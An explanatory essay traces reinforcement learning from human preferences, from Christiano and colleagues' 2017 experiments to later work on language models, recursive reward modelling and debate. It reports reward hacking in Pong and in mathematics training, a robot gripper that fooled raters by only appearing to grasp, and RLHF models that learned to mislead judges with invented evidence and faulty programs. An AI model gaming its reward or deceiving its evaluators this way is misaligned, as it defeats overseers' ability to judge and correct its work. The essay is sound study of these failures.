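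In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a strong preference would make 90 more, worth 46.8. By making one of each, the person can show that the preference is weak, and the robot can then make 50 of each, worth 50.

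In the June 2017 version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of this game in which the person can only state preferences. The published conference version leaves that description out. The connection is fairly loose, because people in the 2017 experiments picked the better clip and did not plan their answers to teach the agent as much as possible. The agent also pursued the predicted reward without considering what it might still learn about the person's goal.

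Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they took the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues, and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson and colleagues. They claimed that the scale was new. The earlier preference methods relied on simple formulas over a limited set of features, and Akrour and colleagues had worked with at most four degrees of freedom in continuous tasks. The 2017 algorithm handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and learned Atari rewards from the images on the screen. It used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but the clips were so short that comparing them took less than ten times as much human time.

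## How well did it work, and where did it fail?

Christiano and colleagues tested their algorithm mainly on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. People made 700 comparisons for each of eight simulated robotics tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score in the Atari games, along with the speedometer in *Enduro* and the count of enemy ships in *BeamRider*, because the reward predictor could have learned to read the score and nothing else about the game. They also dropped a penalty for large motor forces from the robots' rewards, because a person can't see forces in a video.

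The experiments had two baselines. The first, ordinary RL on the true reward, shows what an agent can achieve when it sees its reward at every step. The second, synthetic feedback, shows how the method works when the judge makes no mistakes.

The evidence from human feedback is more limited. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, whereas the baselines are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Contractors who didn't know the algorithm made most of the comparisons, but one of the researchers made them for two robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers also supplied all the feedback for behaviours that had no existing reward function, including the backflip. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues gave the backflip as an example of what a non-expert could teach in as little as 30 minutes, but the paper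 doesn't show this, because the people who taught the backflip had designed the system.

The contractors also followed fairly exact instructions. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they had to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. These experiments therefore tested whether the algorithm could recover a goal that the researchers already knew how to describe.

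### Results on the robots and games

With 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight tasks, although training on a learned reward was less stable. Depending on the task, human comparisons were between half as effective and just as effective as synthetic ones. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robots did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the predictor had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives an agent earlier guidance.

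The exception was Ant, a robot with several legs, where human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback. The advantage probably came from instructing people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning. With only one run, it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

The Atari results were more mixed. In *Pong* and *BeamRider*, agents trained on 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to ordinary RL. In *Seaquest* and *Q\*bert*, agents with synthetic feedback approached that level more slowly. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*, they never reached it but still improved a great deal. Human feedback was usually about as good as synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Human feedback may have been less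 effective because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others working on the same run, or worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their answers on a few stages of training.

Human feedback helped most in *Enduro*, where the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so ordinary RL gets little reward to learn from. People tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices beat the ordinary RL baseline.

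With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of *Q\*bert*, a game in which the player changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them. Christiano and colleagues thought that short clips of the game might be too confusing to judge. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), found that over short periods, human feedback didn't capture small differences in reward, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while synthetic feedback did.

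DeepMind's announcement and the paper describe two of the games differently. According to the announcement, the system "failed to work at all" in *Breakout* and *Q\*bert*, but the paper reports *Breakout* scores of 20, or 50 with enough comparisons. Those scores come from synthetic feedback, so the announcement may have meant the run with human feedback. The announcement also describes the *Enduro* results as superhuman, while the paper describes them only as comparable to those of DQN, an earlier RL algorithm.

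### New behaviours and what they cost

After about 900 comparisons, the Hopper could consistently do backflips and land upright. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a backflip reward function by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip. The two-legged Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, made in under an hour. In *Enduro*, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, though changes in the background confused it. These behaviours had no score, so the evidence for them is a set of videos.

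The published figures for how much behaviour people had to judge don't agree. Christiano and colleagues put it at about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions in the conference version, as did DeepMind in its announcement. A version dated 2023 gives "less than 1%". The higher figure fits the experiments better. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, which is 0.55 percent of the 50 million steps in a run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips total 45 minutes, or about 1 percent of the robot's 70 hours of experience.

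Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine and cost roughly $25. Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the feedback further would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as the labour.

Amodei was more cautious about harder tasks, telling The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments (*OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*). He suggested that people could convey more in less time by using language or by pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

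### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. They used synthetic feedback in all of them, so the results don't show which parts help most when people make mistakes in their feedback.

One test trained the predictor on the total true reward of each clip instead of on comparisons between clips. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, even though an exact score contains more information than a choice. Rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes the exact numbers hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither form of feedback was consistently better.

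Another test, run only on the robot tasks, replaced clips with single frames. Performance fell sharply, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips improved the predictor more per comparison but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers tried to use clips of that length.

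### Endless rallies in *Pong*

In one ablation, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" collected all the comparisons at the start of training, so the reward predictor stopped learning while the agent continued to change. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It hit the ball back and forth in the same sequence indefinitely.

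This probably happened because an untrained player constantly misses the ball and almost never scores, so comparisons of its play would teach the predictor that missing is bad but little about winning a point. Once the agent could return every ball, it faced situations that the comparisons had hardly covered. Leike and colleagues called the result reward hacking and explained that a predictor without new feedback can overestimate the reward for unfamiliar behaviour.

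The frozen reward predictor gave the *Pong* agent a bad goal, even though the program that answered the queries made no mistakes. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had predicted a similar weakness in reward pretraining.

Training the predictor more fully doesn't remove the problem. In the 2018 follow-up, the researchers froze predictors from successful Atari runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes one such run, in which the predicted reward kept rising while the real game score plummeted. This is a strong argument for the 2017 design, in which people give feedback throughout training and so can see strange behaviour and mark it down.

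### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

That safeguard works only if the person can see that something is wrong. In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a robot that was being trained to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people comparing the clips had to judge depth from a flat image, and they rewarded this behavior. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

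The paper doesn't mention the gripper, and OpenAI didn't report how often the trick worked. The example is still important because its cause was different from the one in *Pong*. The *Pong* predictor had too few judgments of the agent's later behaviour, and more of them would have corrected it. With the gripper, more judgments from the same camera angle would have made the predictor more confident in the wrong answer. The white lines helped by improving the judgments, but somebody at OpenAI had to notice the trick before adding them.

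### Few judgments and hard judgments

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", people took three to five seconds to answer the average query, but the scalable oversight problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerned judgments that might take hours. The 2017 algorithm made it possible to train on far fewer judgments, but it did not make slow judgments faster or difficult ones more accurate.

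If each of 5,000 judgments took three hours, they would cost about $109,000 at the same minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. An office robot might need more or fewer judgments than an Atari agent, but with labor costing so much more than computing, reducing the number would no longer bring diminishing returns. Short clips wouldn't solve the problem, because a clip of a robot smoothing a rug doesn't show what is underneath.

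Some work is hard to judge even when feedback is cheap. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) called this problem informed oversight. It involves systems that are complex and may be deceptive. The paper distinguished it from scalable oversight, which it described as the problem of expensive feedback.

Taylor and colleagues' main example is a system that writes novels. It could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Even a reader far more intelligent than the system might miss the plagiarism, because copying a book is easier than finding the original among all the books ever written. They discussed Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report along with its work, such as a list of the books it drew on. It is hard to decide what the report should contain when nobody has thought of every way to cheat,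 and to train the system to report things that lower its score.

The gripper failure is a small example of the informed oversight problem. Feedback took seconds, and the people giving it were much more intelligent than the robot, but they still misjudged its behavior.

### From video clips to text

Researchers soon applied the method to language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people chose the best of four texts, so they could compare more options for each prompt they read. Training also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, partly to keep it within the range where the reward model was valid. This was another way to address the weakness that the frozen predictors had exposed. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI selected contractors partly by how well their rankings agreed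 with the researchers' own. That makes feedback more consistent, but it can't catch errors that the researchers would also miss.

Text can take much longer to judge than a clip of *Pong*. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (including Steinhardt, who also worked on the 2016 paper) tested how well people judge text when they don't have enough time. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten computing and electronics students ten minutes to judge each program. The participants saw output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

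In one of the question-answering experiments, people accepted 41.0 percent of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 percent after it. The share of faulty programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models hardly became more accurate, but they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tried.

The result for programs is less direct, because the training reward came from two simple automatic tests instead of human judgment. But this substitute matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other's. The study also fits the 2016 definition closely. People without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions, so good judgments were possible but too slow to use throughout training.

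### Help for the evaluator

Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for work that people can't evaluate without help. A person trains an assistant on a task that is easy to judge. The assistant then helps the person judge a more capable agent, which may help judge the next one. To train an agent to write a novel, for example, a person might use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop.

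The proposal assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. The assistants must also evaluate every aspect that matters, since the agent could let any aspect they miss get worse. Leike and colleagues did not settle whether small errors by one assistant would lead to larger ones in the next agent.

Another proposal is debate, where two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Non-experts chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be wrong, and accuracy changed from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference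 that could easily be due to chance.

These results modestly favour debate. The people who read debates started below the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing and finished not far above it. Carro and colleagues had also arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so there was a lot of room for correction. Most of the weaker AI models that judged the debates gained little or no accuracy, and some became less accurate.

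*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested debate during training, with an AI judge in place of a person. A Gemini model learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker, fixed Gemini model judged its solutions. The judge wasn't given the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could measure its mistakes. Without debate, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, much as with the frozen Atari predictors.

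Kenton and colleagues then also trained the model to act as a critic, rewarding it when it persuaded the judge that a solution was wrong. This resembles the adversarial reward function that Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the reward came from the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more than the gain in peak accuracy because, on work without known answers, a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

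The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.
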